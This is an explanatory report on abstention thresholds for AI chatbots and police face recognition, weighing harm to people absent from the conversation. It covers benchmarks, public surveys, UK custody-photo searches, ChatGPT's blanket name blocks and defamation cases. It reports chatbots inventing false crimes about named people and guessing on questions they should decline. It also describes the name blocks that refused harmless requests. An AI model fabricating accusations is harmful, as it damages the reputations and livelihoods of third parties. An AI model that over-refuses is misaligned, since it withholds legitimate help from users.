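| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Other questions declined | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
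| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 88.0% | 0.757 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

The first four models are almost equally accurate on the answerable questions, but their UtilityAUC ranges from 0.748 to 0.823. GPT-5.6 Sol is the most accurate of the five but has the lowest UtilityAUC. Per 100 questions, answerable and unanswerable combined, it gave about 37 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, while Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 31 correct answers and 12 wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's willingness to answer helped it in subjects where the penalty for errors was low and hurt it where the penalty was high.

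Much of this difference would remain even if all errors were weighted equally, because half of the questions have no right answer, so the test favors cautious models. An operator whose users mostly ask answerable questions might rank the models differently. The results suggest that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it declines when it should. They are weaker evidence that some models are more cautious when an error would be serious.

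When they reasoned before answering, all four models tested became more accurate on answerable questions but also answered more of the questions they should have declined. MiMo V2.5's accuracy rose from 60% to 74%, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 82% to 58%, and its UtilityAUC dropped to 0.691. GPT-5.6 Luna's UtilityAUC rose from 0.699 to 0.732 at the highest reasoning setting. UtilityAUC barely changed for the other two models.

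Lei and colleagues tested whether chatbots could judge harm themselves, without ratings. They prompted four models to assess the consequences of a wrong answer first, and to be more cautious when those consequences were serious. Three of the four scored lower than when simply told to answer only when confident. Qwen3.7 Plus, for instance, fell from 0.768 to 0.666. Models that can rank harms reasonably well when comparing four questions may still be poor at judging one question alone.

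The researchers also chose the penalty for a needless refusal. They set it at 2, the same as the median penalty for an error, reasoning that a user who gets no answer may turn to customer support, which can handle only so many requests. For an answerable question whose error penalty is 2 or less, the threshold is then zero or below, so the best policy is to guess.

The models' ranking stayed much the same for refusal penalties between 0.5 and 4, and changed substantially only at about 16 and above. But thresholds are much more sensitive to this penalty. If the penalty for an accusation is 4.41, the threshold is 72% with a refusal penalty of 0.5 and 8% with a refusal penalty of 4. A refusal penalty that is good enough for comparing models could therefore be useless for protecting Tarrowby.

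### Research on people outside the conversation

Research on AI assistants commonly focuses on the person asking, as UtilityBench does. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were designed around one user but came to involve other people, in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*. They identified 118 "risk instances", each a distinct way this could go wrong, and classified the people involved. Some instances involved more than one kind of person, so there were 123 classifications.

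Of these, 100 (81%) concerned people directly involved with the assistant. They included 56 about people who shared or jointly used it and 41 about people who communicated with the user through it, such as a colleague who receives an email the assistant wrote. These people can see what the assistant produces and object to it. The other 23 concerned people involved indirectly. Fifteen were about people near a microphone or camera or otherwise exposed to what the assistant did, and only eight were about people who, like Tarrowby, appeared in information the assistant handled.

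Most of the examples in that last group concern privacy, such as an assistant that draws sensitive conclusions about a user's friends from old emails. In the example closest to a false accusation, an impostor got an assistant to broadcast false claims about someone. Only 32 of the 118 instances came with a remedy that researchers had built or tested.

Chen and colleagues warn that their counts don't measure how often these risks occur or how serious they are. They were also less likely to find cases like Tarrowby's because their search included terms such as "bystander" and "third-party" but not "defamation", and it did not systematically cover court cases. The low number is therefore evidence of what researchers on assistants have studied, and operators looking for a value of h will find little help in that literature.

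### False convictions and false acquittals

The practice of asking people to weigh harm to an accused person against other harms has a longer history in criminal justice. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, Kaplan's formula gives a standard of proof of 91%. For the landlord's question, a 91% standard is equivalent to counting nearly three quarters of Tarrowby's harm.

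Most Americans don't seem to share Blackstone's view that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go free, although the result depends on how pollsters ask. In *Error Aversions and Due Process*, Garrett and Mitchell (2023) compared the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey that makes people choose the worse error, with their own surveys, which let respondents call the two errors equally bad.

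| Question | False conviction worse | Equally bad | False acquittal worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is worse, to convict an innocent person or let a guilty one go free? | 74% | Not offered | 26% |
| Which error causes more harm to society? (three options) | 25% | 61% | 14% |
| Which error causes more harm to society? (five options) | 20% | 63% | 17% |

The second row combines seven studies with over 12,000 respondents, whom a survey company recruited to match the US adult population. The third comes from about 2,300 people, who could also say whether one error was "much" or "somewhat" more harmful. Other questions gave similar results, which suggests that the large group in the middle was not avoiding a hard choice. When respondents imagined serving on a jury in a particular case, from drunk driving to murder, most were still equally worried about both errors.

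Taken literally, "equally bad" means a 50% standard of proof, and applying it to the landlord's question would mean counting only a twentieth of Tarrowby's harm. But the answer doesn't transfer easily to that question, because the respondents were judging harm to society, including crimes a freed offender might commit. A landlord who unknowingly accepts a tenant with an old conviction faces a much smaller danger.

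The respondents may also have overlooked part of the harm. In newer work, described in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, the same researchers point out that when a court convicts the wrong person for a real crime, the guilty person also goes free, just as the attacker does when the detective names the wrong man. Anyone who considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad is either forgetting the free offender or giving the innocent person's suffering very little weight.

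Two of Garrett and Mitchell's other questions seem to offer a numerical ratio. One asked people to divide 100 unavoidable errors between false convictions and false acquittals. The average split was 39:61, and the median was 50:50. But someone who wanted to minimise total harm would choose 100 of whichever error they considered less harmful, even if the difference were slight. The average split probably reflects a sense of balance or fairness, so it does not show that people consider a false conviction about one and a half times as bad as a false acquittal.

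The other question was how much extra tax people would pay each year to reduce each error. On average, they offered $69.49 more to reduce false convictions than to reduce the other error, though most offered nothing for either or the same amount for both. The question didn't specify how many errors the money would prevent, so the answers can't be used to calculate a price per false conviction.

People can also disagree with Blackstone's maxim for different reasons. In a Texas assault trial that Garrett and Mitchell describe, 49 of 61 prospective jurors disagreed with it. The appeal court noted that these jurors might have thought ten was the wrong number or rejected the idea that any error was acceptable.

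Answers to these questions still predict decisions. In one mock-jury study, 58% of the people who most wanted to avoid false acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25% of those who most wanted to avoid false convictions, although both groups saw the same evidence. Reminding people of the legal principle may do little to change their votes. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice, a defence lawyer's appeal to Blackstone in a mock burglary trial has so far failed to sway jurors inclined to convict.

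The public's view also differs from that of lawyers and may be changing. The American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015) summarizes research by Nicholas Scurich, who contrasts jurists' traditional fear of convicting the innocent with the near indifference of college students. *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free* (Uhl, 2023), a study of a representative German sample, describes a worldwide shift in public opinion towards punishing the guilty. *Citizen attitudes toward errors in criminal justice* (Xiong, Greenleaf and Goldschmidt), which uses data from several countries, also describes declining acceptance of Blackstone's ratio. An operator who took h from opinion polls would have to lower the threshold as the public grew more worried about crime, even if a false accusation harmed the accused just as much as before.

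### False matches in police face recognition

Face recognition software compares a photograph with a database and reports a match if two faces are similar enough. A false match can lead police to an innocent person who has no part in the search, so public tolerance for such errors is a closer guide to Tarrowby's case.

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a survey of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, drawn at random from a standing panel. Police use of the technology was supported by 64% and opposed by 11%. From a list of possible concerns, 49% chose the risk of falsely identifying suspects, but only 19% chose the technology being unreliable or inaccurate. These two options describe much the same failure, so more people may have chosen the first because it mentions those affected.

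Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray report on the University of Reading's research blog that they surveyed 1,001 people in England and Wales in January 2026. Almost 80% were comfortable with police using the technology to look for people on watchlists, but only about 55% trusted the police to use it responsibly. In 2020, the figures for the whole UK were 79% and 63%. Only about one in ten people in the 2026 survey felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when the technology was used.

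The questions reported from the two surveys don't cover how many false matches people would accept. A US poll of 3,151 adult internet users came closer. According to Futurism, pollsters asked whether police should be allowed to use the software to help find suspects "if the software is correct 90 [percent] of the time". Security Magazine reports that support rose with the accuracy stated in the question.

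"Correct 90 percent of the time" can mean very different things. Suppose a camera scans 10,000 people, ten of whom are wanted. If the software correctly classifies 90% of each group, it flags nine wanted people and 999 innocent ones, so more than 99% of its matches are false. If 90% of its matches are correct, it flags one innocent person for every nine wanted ones. A respondent who would accept the second system might find the first unacceptable. It would be better to ask respondents how many of every 100 people stopped because of a match could be innocent before police should give up the software.

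### When the raters expect to be users

People may underestimate an error's harm if they expect someone else to suffer it. Suppose 90 of 100 raters imagine themselves as the landlord and put the harm to Tarrowby at 2 points, while the other 10 imagine themselves as Tarrowby and put it at 20. The average of 3.8 points gives a threshold of 74%, and the median of 2 points gives 62.5%. If all 100 had imagined themselves as Tarrowby, the threshold would be 93%. Ratings from a chatbot's users could be even more one-sided, because people like Tarrowby aren't among them.

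Surveys provide some evidence for this. When Pew Research Center asked US adults whether widespread police use of face recognition would lead to more false arrests, 28% of Black adults said it definitely would, compared with 19% of Hispanic adults and 11% of White adults. In the Home Office survey, Black respondents were more likely than others to oppose police use of the technology. Support was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who didn't trust them at all. Garrett and Mitchell found that people who considered false convictions worse also worried more about being falsely accused.

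But these are correlations, and none isolates self-interest. Black respondents may know more about past errors, and the Pew question was about how likely false arrests are, not how harmful they are. Garrett and Mitchell also found that having been falsely accused of a serious crime, or having a close relative who had been, did not predict which error people considered worse. In that study, 152 of the 1,716 participants reported such an experience.

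Asking only people who have been harmed by false reports would create the opposite problem. They gain nothing when the chatbot answers the landlord correctly, so they might reasonably want it never to discuss anyone's criminal record. Their experience is useful for estimating h, but estimates of b, u and a have to come from the landlord's side.

Another approach is to have raters choose a rule before they know which person they will be. A rater with an equal chance of being the landlord or Tarrowby would do best on average under the full-cost threshold, because it gives the two of them the best combined outcome. To choose well, the rater would still need to know how much a false report harms the person it describes, and people who have lost a home or a job because of one are best placed to explain that.

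## Observation of deployed systems: police face searches and chatbot name blocks

Few operators publish their thresholds, but official documents and press reports describe two decisions to make a working system answer less often. British police chiefs raised the threshold for suggesting suspects from photographs and reversed the change a month later. OpenAI made ChatGPT end the conversation whenever certain people's names came up.

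### Searching custody photographs

UK police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. All forces share these through the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests reports about 25,000 searches a month.

The software, from the German company Cognitec, gives each custody photograph a similarity score and lists those above a match threshold, starting with the most similar. A trained operator reviews the list and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting. The system abstains by returning an empty list when no photograph reaches the threshold.

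A similarity score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a match has an 80% chance of being right. In a police face search, the threshold controls only who appears on a list, whereas a landlord using a chatbot can act on its answer at once. The threshold for listing someone can be much lower than the threshold for arresting them, as long as officers don't treat being on the list as grounds for arrest.

A false match wastes some police time, but it may do far more harm to the person in the custody photograph. Some of those people shouldn't be in the database. Computer Weekly reports that Fraser Sampson, then biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, estimated in 2023 that it probably held several million photographs unlawfully.

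When a search misses a correct match, the police lose a lead, but the victim of the crime and anyone the offender goes on to harm lose too. A higher threshold therefore protects people who might be wrongly matched but harms victims, and neither group takes part in the search.

### False matches in the laboratory

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the Cognitec software for the Home Office. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not, so any match in the second group was false.

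The table shows how often the software found the right person and how often it returned a false match for someone who wasn't in the database.

| Match threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | Black women | Asian women | Asian men | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
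| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to produce a false match as one for a white woman. The rate of false matches at that threshold also varied by age: it was 0.1% for people over 41 and between 2.2% and 5.2% for the younger groups.

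The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match can turn someone in the database into a potential suspect, but doesn't directly affect the unknown suspect in the crime photograph. Most of the people the software wrongly listed belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph, so the innocent people at highest risk were also mainly Black and Asian.

Because police don't search for each group equally often, the laboratory recalculated its results as if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people arrested. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 9% of the top false matches but only about 1% of the arrests in the figures used. Asian men made up 27% of the false matches and 7% of the arrests. White men had the largest share of false matches, at 29%, but made up 69% of the arrests.

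Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches in the test, but the software also missed some correct matches, at rates that differed by race. It found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people (83% for Black men). If the same pattern holds in real investigations, a stricter setting would miss more of the Black men in the database, and victims of any crimes they committed would be less likely to see them caught.

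The test is better evidence about differences between groups than about the number of false matches in police work. The volunteers' photographs were generally clear, while images from security cameras often aren't. The police database is also about 100 times as large, so the software has many more chances to find a lookalike. If each set of 180,000 photographs had an independent 0.2% chance of producing a false match, a search of 19 million would have about a 19% chance. This estimate is crude, partly because the test database held equal numbers of each group and the police database probably doesn't.

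Some of the problem is old software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the version tested came out in 2020, and Cognitec has updated the software several times since.

### The month with a higher threshold

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the published report, which dates from October 2025. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reconstructs the events from internal documents. In September 2024, the chiefs learned that an earlier laboratory review had found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold.

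The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledges that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias, but also records complaints that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit".

The higher threshold almost certainly caused the fall in matches. Raising a threshold can only remove people from the lists for the same photographs, and police are unlikely to have drastically changed the kind of pictures they searched within a month. But the figures don't show whether the reversal was a mistake, because they count all possible matches, correct or not.

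Out of every 100 searches, 42 stopped returning a match. If the threshold rose from 0.8 to 0.9 and the police photographs were as clear as the laboratory's, the higher setting would find about 92% of the people who are in the database. At most 14 searches could have found the right person at that setting, so at most 15 were for someone in the database. The lower setting would have found nearly all 15, so only about one of the 42 lost matches would have been correct, and the forces would have been complaining mostly about losing false matches.

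Poor photographs could reverse that conclusion. If the right man scores 0.82 because the camera caught him at a bad angle, he drops off the list along with the lookalikes. The National Physical Laboratory warns that poor images may need a different threshold. In the worst case, all 42 lost leads were correct, and the change removed three quarters of the correct leads police would have had.

Police could find out fairly easily which estimate is closer to the truth. Every match above a strict threshold also appears under a looser one, so they could keep the looser setting and record each match's score and the result of the investigation. After a year, they could count how many offenders and how many innocent people a stricter setting would have removed. These counts would omit offenders whom police never identified, but they would be a much better basis for choosing a threshold than the number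 of names the software returns.

Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use in late 2025, but published results suggest it was about 0.8 or lower. The Home Office says that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database, and only thresholds in that range did so in the laboratory. This inference assumes that the statement refers to the same tests. Forces are more open about live face recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* gives a threshold of 0.64 for both the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, and says South Wales Police requires a full rationale for lowering it. The live systems use different software, so the two thresholds aren't comparable.

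The system's users made the complaints that led to the reversal. Innocent people on the lists had little chance to object, since they usually don't know about the searches. The ICO, their data protection regulator, didn't know about the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

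### Review by trained officers

The Home Office's main reply is that software never decides whom to investigate. A trained operator and an investigating officer visually check every possible match, and officers must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. If these safeguards work, a low threshold may be sensible, because people can discard bad matches but can't examine any the software withholds.

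How low the threshold should be depends largely on how well officers catch false matches. Suppose a correct lead is worth 5 points to the police and the victim together, and a wrongful arrest does 20 points of harm. If officers stop 99 out of 100 false matches, a false match does 0.2 points of harm on average, and it is worth showing any match with at least a 4% chance of being right. If officers stop only 90 out of 100, the average harm is 2 points and the minimum chance rises to 29%. This calculation ignores the time officers spend checking.

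As late as November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the council's documents. Wilding and Boffey add that nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match. In a statement quoted in Gould's *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (2026), the elected police and crime commissioners welcomed the absence of known harm but called it "more by luck than design".

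In January 2026, police arrested Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, while he was working at his parents' home in Southampton. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that he had never visited the city. Facial recognition software had matched him with footage of another man of South Asian heritage who, he said, looked ten years younger. Police held him for close to ten hours and released him at 2 a.m. He is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police.

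The force said that human visual assessment also contributed to the decision to arrest him, according to People of Color in Tech (2026). This makes the case a bigger problem for the Home Office's argument, because the check that should have caught the mistake seems to have confirmed it. A lookalike chosen from millions of photographs is likely to fool a person as well as the software.

A higher threshold might well have kept Choudhury off the list, since false matches for Asian men in the laboratory fell from 5.3% at a threshold of 0.8 to 0.4% at 0.85 and none at 0.9. But the arrest doesn't show that reversing the threshold change harmed him. Showing that would require his similarity score and the two thresholds that police used in 2024. A single case also can't establish the rate of wrongful arrests or how many burglars the lower threshold helped to catch.

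In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales published the inspection the Home Office had requested. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes the main findings from the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence, and some acted without making enough further inquiries. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, and forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

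These findings weaken the argument that review makes the threshold unimportant, but they don't show how often officers take a match as proof. The system may still do more good than harm if one officer in a hundred does so, but if one in ten does, the calculation above suggests that the software should be far more selective about the names it shows.

*Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, gives some newer totals that it attributes to the inspectors. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is about 216,000 searches with a possible match, compared with about 41,000 if the share had stayed at 14%. The share may have risen from 56% to 74% without police lowering the threshold again, since clearer pictures or a larger database would also raise it.

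In 2025, the same inspectorate also urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and recommended that they search the available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. That advice protects victims whose cases would otherwise go unsolved, but it also exposes more people in the database to false matches unless the software or the checks improve.

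Better software could make the dispute over the threshold much less important. The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in the laboratory's tests the algorithm found the right person every time and returned no false matches for any group, across a range of thresholds. With results like these, police wouldn't have to choose between missing suspects and risking wrongful arrests. But perfect results on clear photographs don't guarantee good results when police search for blurred faces among 19 million others. The Home Office expected the new algorithm to enter service in 2026, yet the inspectors' report that November still described bias in the algorithm police were using.

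The government also plans to legislate and to create an independent body to oversee these choices, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). The body could require forces to publish their thresholds and record what happens to each match. It could also represent people in the database, who had no one to do so when the forces complained in 2024.

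### ChatGPT's blocked names

At the end of November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the name David Mayer would end a conversation. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, if the name appeared anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, ChatGPT replied that it was unable to produce a response and closed the chat. Asking it to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same result, which suggests that the filter checked ChatGPT's output as well as the prompt.

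*Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) lists five other blocked names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Several of these people had complained about false statements. ChatGPT had generated a false claim that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, and he later settled with OpenAI out of court. It had also generated a false accusation of sexual harassment against Turley.

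The complaints probably led to the blocks, though this isn't proven for every name. 404 Media found no obvious explanation for the block on Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who writes about AI. One theory was that the filter covered writers whose work the New York Times cites in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, since the newspaper had published both Zittrain and Turley. But when the reporters entered the names of other writers cited in the case, ChatGPT answered normally. This is good evidence against the lawsuit theory, though it can't show what OpenAI intended.

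Unlike a confidence threshold, a fixed list of names blocks a response whenever a listed name appears, however likely the answer is to be right. ChatGPT therefore couldn't say where Turley taught, although the answer was easy to check and harmless. In terms of the formula, OpenAI had set a threshold above 100% for every question about six names and left it unchanged for everyone else.

The list also protected only people who had already come to OpenAI's attention. Turley and Hood found out about the false claims and had the means to publicise them. Tarrowby, who never learns what the chatbot told the landlord, would not get onto such a list. Even if he did, he would already have lost the flat.

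The name filter was hard to evade, however. Users who tried elaborate ways around it still got an error, whereas experiments on small models show that a request for a short reply can undo a threshold the model has learned to follow. Software outside the model can reliably enforce even a crude rule.

However, the block applied only to the consumer ChatGPT apps and did not change what the models had learned. Willison reports that it did not affect the programming interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models. A background-checking service built on the same model, without its own filter, could still have harmed Turley by repeating the false story, perhaps to readers with more reason to act on it.

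### The cost of being left out

The filter couldn't distinguish between people with the same name. The best-known David Mayer in the press coverage was a theatre historian in Manchester who had died the year before. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watchlist had once used the historian's name, and the historian had faced restrictions on travel and communication as a result. Nobody could be sure which David Mayer the block was for. If it was for the rebel, it repeated the same confusion after the historian's death.

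The name blocks also made ChatGPT less useful to some users. Someone called David Faber couldn't ask for help with a CV that included his name, and a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't paste in a class list. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* mentions such unintended effects on people who share a blocked name, and the risk that attackers could exploit the filter. For example, someone could add a blocked name to a document to keep ChatGPT from summarising it.

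Turley objected to the remedy almost as strongly as to the original falsehood. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, he complains that OpenAI never contacted him, and that it removed him instead of the error, so that he could "either be seen falsely as a felon or be unseen entirely". He asks whether people should have a positive right to be known, alongside the right to be forgotten, though he notes that no established US precedent supports one.

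His complaint challenges the assumption that abstaining does the absent person no harm. A tenant may be happy for a chatbot to ignore him, but an author or a small business may lose readers or customers. Such a loss lowers the full-cost threshold, as the danger to the attacked woman did in the detective's case. If silence meant a loss of 2 points for Tarrowby, the threshold for the landlord's question would fall from 0.93 to 0.84.

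h is also small for a question about Turley's books, because a wrong publication date does him little harm, so the threshold should be much lower still. But h is large for a claim that he harassed a student, and saying nothing on that point does him no harm.

OpenAI could have served Turley better with a narrower rule, such as blocking only allegations of misconduct against him that lacked a reliable source. The software would have had to recognise allegations, which is harder than recognising a name, and it would sometimes have failed. A complete block is understandable as an emergency measure after a serious complaint, but Turley wrote that for more than a year users had been getting error messages when they asked about him.

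It is unclear whether all six blocks are still in place. The reports that identify them date from around December 2024, and a limited search found no later test of the full list. Such a test would be easy to run, but a normal answer today wouldn't show whether OpenAI had abandoned the approach or replaced the list with a less visible filter.

### What the companies tell their models

Rules that apply to a whole model could protect people who have never complained. The first version of OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec of May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

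This ranking puts abstention above every kind of error, but not by any stated amount. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0, any penalty above zero for an error fits the same order, so the threshold could be anywhere between 0% and 100%. The 2025 versions added that models should be more cautious when a wrong answer could do serious harm. They also included an instruction to decline requests for private or sensitive information about people. That rule would often protect Tarrowby, but it is meant to keep correct answers from harming someone's privacy.

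In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within limits set by OpenAI. The landlord wants an answer, so concern for Tarrowby has to come mainly from harm minimisation. With a list of values, the model has to judge how much a stranger's home counts against a user's convenience.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is more explicit about outsiders. It lists third parties among those Claude should avoid harming, and compares Claude to a conscientious professional who won't harm or deceive other people on a client's behalf. Claude should weigh how likely and severe a harm is and how many people it affects. It should also consider consent, because someone who asks for information that endangers only himself has accepted the risk. Tarrowby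 hasn't, which is a reason to give his harm at least full weight, much as in Fletcher's argument about accidents.

Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated about doubtful facts and to admit when it doesn't know. It also says that an unhelpful reply has real downsides and is never automatically safe, which counts against refusing every question about a private person. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. For the landlord's question, that means considering 100 landlords and the 100 people they ask about, as in the full-cost threshold calculation. The constitution gives no number for that threshold, or for w.

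Both companies therefore prefer an honest "I don't know" to a confident mistake, and Anthropic says more about people outside the conversation. That isn't enough to conclude that Claude is safer for Tarrowby. OpenAI had ranked no answer above a wrong one since 2024, yet in tests by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Differences between the companies' models could also come from their training data or rewards. To isolate the effect of a written rule, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in that rule, then ask both about people like Tarrowby.

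## Court cases over false statements about people

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a number for how much weight to give harm to people other than the user. Courts have to put a number on such harm whenever they award damages for a false statement.

The prospect of damages raises a provider's threshold by an amount that depends on how often falsely accused people discover the error, sue and win. The table assumes that a false report does Tarrowby 20 points of harm, that a successful claimant recovers all 20, and that the provider earns what an answer is worth to the landlord.

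| Share of falsely accused people who recover their loss | Provider's expected payment per false report | Provider's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.88 |
| All | 20 | 0.93 |

The first 10% of successful claims raise the threshold more than the other 90% do, so even a weak legal remedy could change a provider's behaviour if people use it.

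### Two standards of fault

According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), an American defamation plaintiff must prove that the defendant published a false statement that damages reputations, was at fault in doing so, and caused harm. A statement is "published" if someone other than the plaintiff receives it, so a chatbot's private reply to a landlord is enough.

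A private person like Tarrowby only has to prove negligence, but a public figure has to prove "actual malice", which doesn't require spite. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, takes the definition from *New York Times v. Sullivan*: the defendant knew that the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence that the people in the organisation responsible for the publication had this knowledge or recklessness. A language model can't have the required state of mind, so what matters is what the company's staff knew.

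In theory, a provider has more reason to be careful about Tarrowby than about a film star. If its chatbot invents a conviction, the provider is liable to Tarrowby for mere carelessness, but to the film star only if someone at the company knew of the problem or recklessly ignored it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. The summary incorrectly stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host and spokesman for the foundation, of embezzling its money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, doubted the claim. He established within about an hour and a half that it was false, according to the ABA Journal, and never published it.

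Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The court gave three grounds, and according to Tedone, any one of them would have defeated the claim.

One ground was that nobody in Riehl's position would have believed the answer. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that, under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could take it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he knew from experience that it made things up. The version he used also had a knowledge cut-off date earlier than the lawsuit it supposedly summarised.

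This reasoning depends heavily on who read the answer. The landlord doesn't sit on a board with Tarrowby and may never have caught a chatbot inventing something. A court that gave great weight to the warnings could still extend the same protection to the chatbot's answer to him. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* observes that if warnings are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind have no future. Walters had made a similar objection before the ruling. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that he called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits a story may be untrue and then tells it anyway.

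AEI, an American think tank, sees a benefit in the ruling because it encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. A warning helps the landlord, who can decide whether to check the answer before relying on it. Tarrowby never sees the warning, and it helps him only if the landlord checks. If the warning leads landlords to catch a quarter of false reports, the average harm to Tarrowby falls from 20 points to 15, and the full-cost threshold falls from 0.93 to 0.91. If the warning is also a complete legal defence, the provider's own threshold drops to 0.25, even though three quarters of the harm remains.

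Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would produce falsehoods. The court replied that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI couldn't operate a language model without being liable for the model's mistakes, however careful the company was. The court was right that the argument made reasonable care irrelevant. But strict liability wouldn't have forced OpenAI to shut ChatGPT down, since the company could have withheld the riskiest answers and paid damages for the remaining errors.

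Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. A stronger negligence claim would identify a specific precaution that OpenAI failed to take. A future plaintiff could argue that a careful provider would withhold accusations against named people unless it had a reliable source, and could support this with test results showing how many false accusations the precaution prevents and how many useful answers it blocks. That is the comparison in Learned Hand's test, and with the landlord's numbers it leads to the full-cost threshold.

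The Georgia court instead judged OpenAI by the skill and care that members of its profession normally exercise. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters didn't challenge this. According to Eric Goldman's blog, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard. If every provider used the user-only threshold, a court that judged them by common practice would find all of them careful.

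As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice to win. The court found none, again citing OpenAI's efforts to prevent errors and warn users about them.

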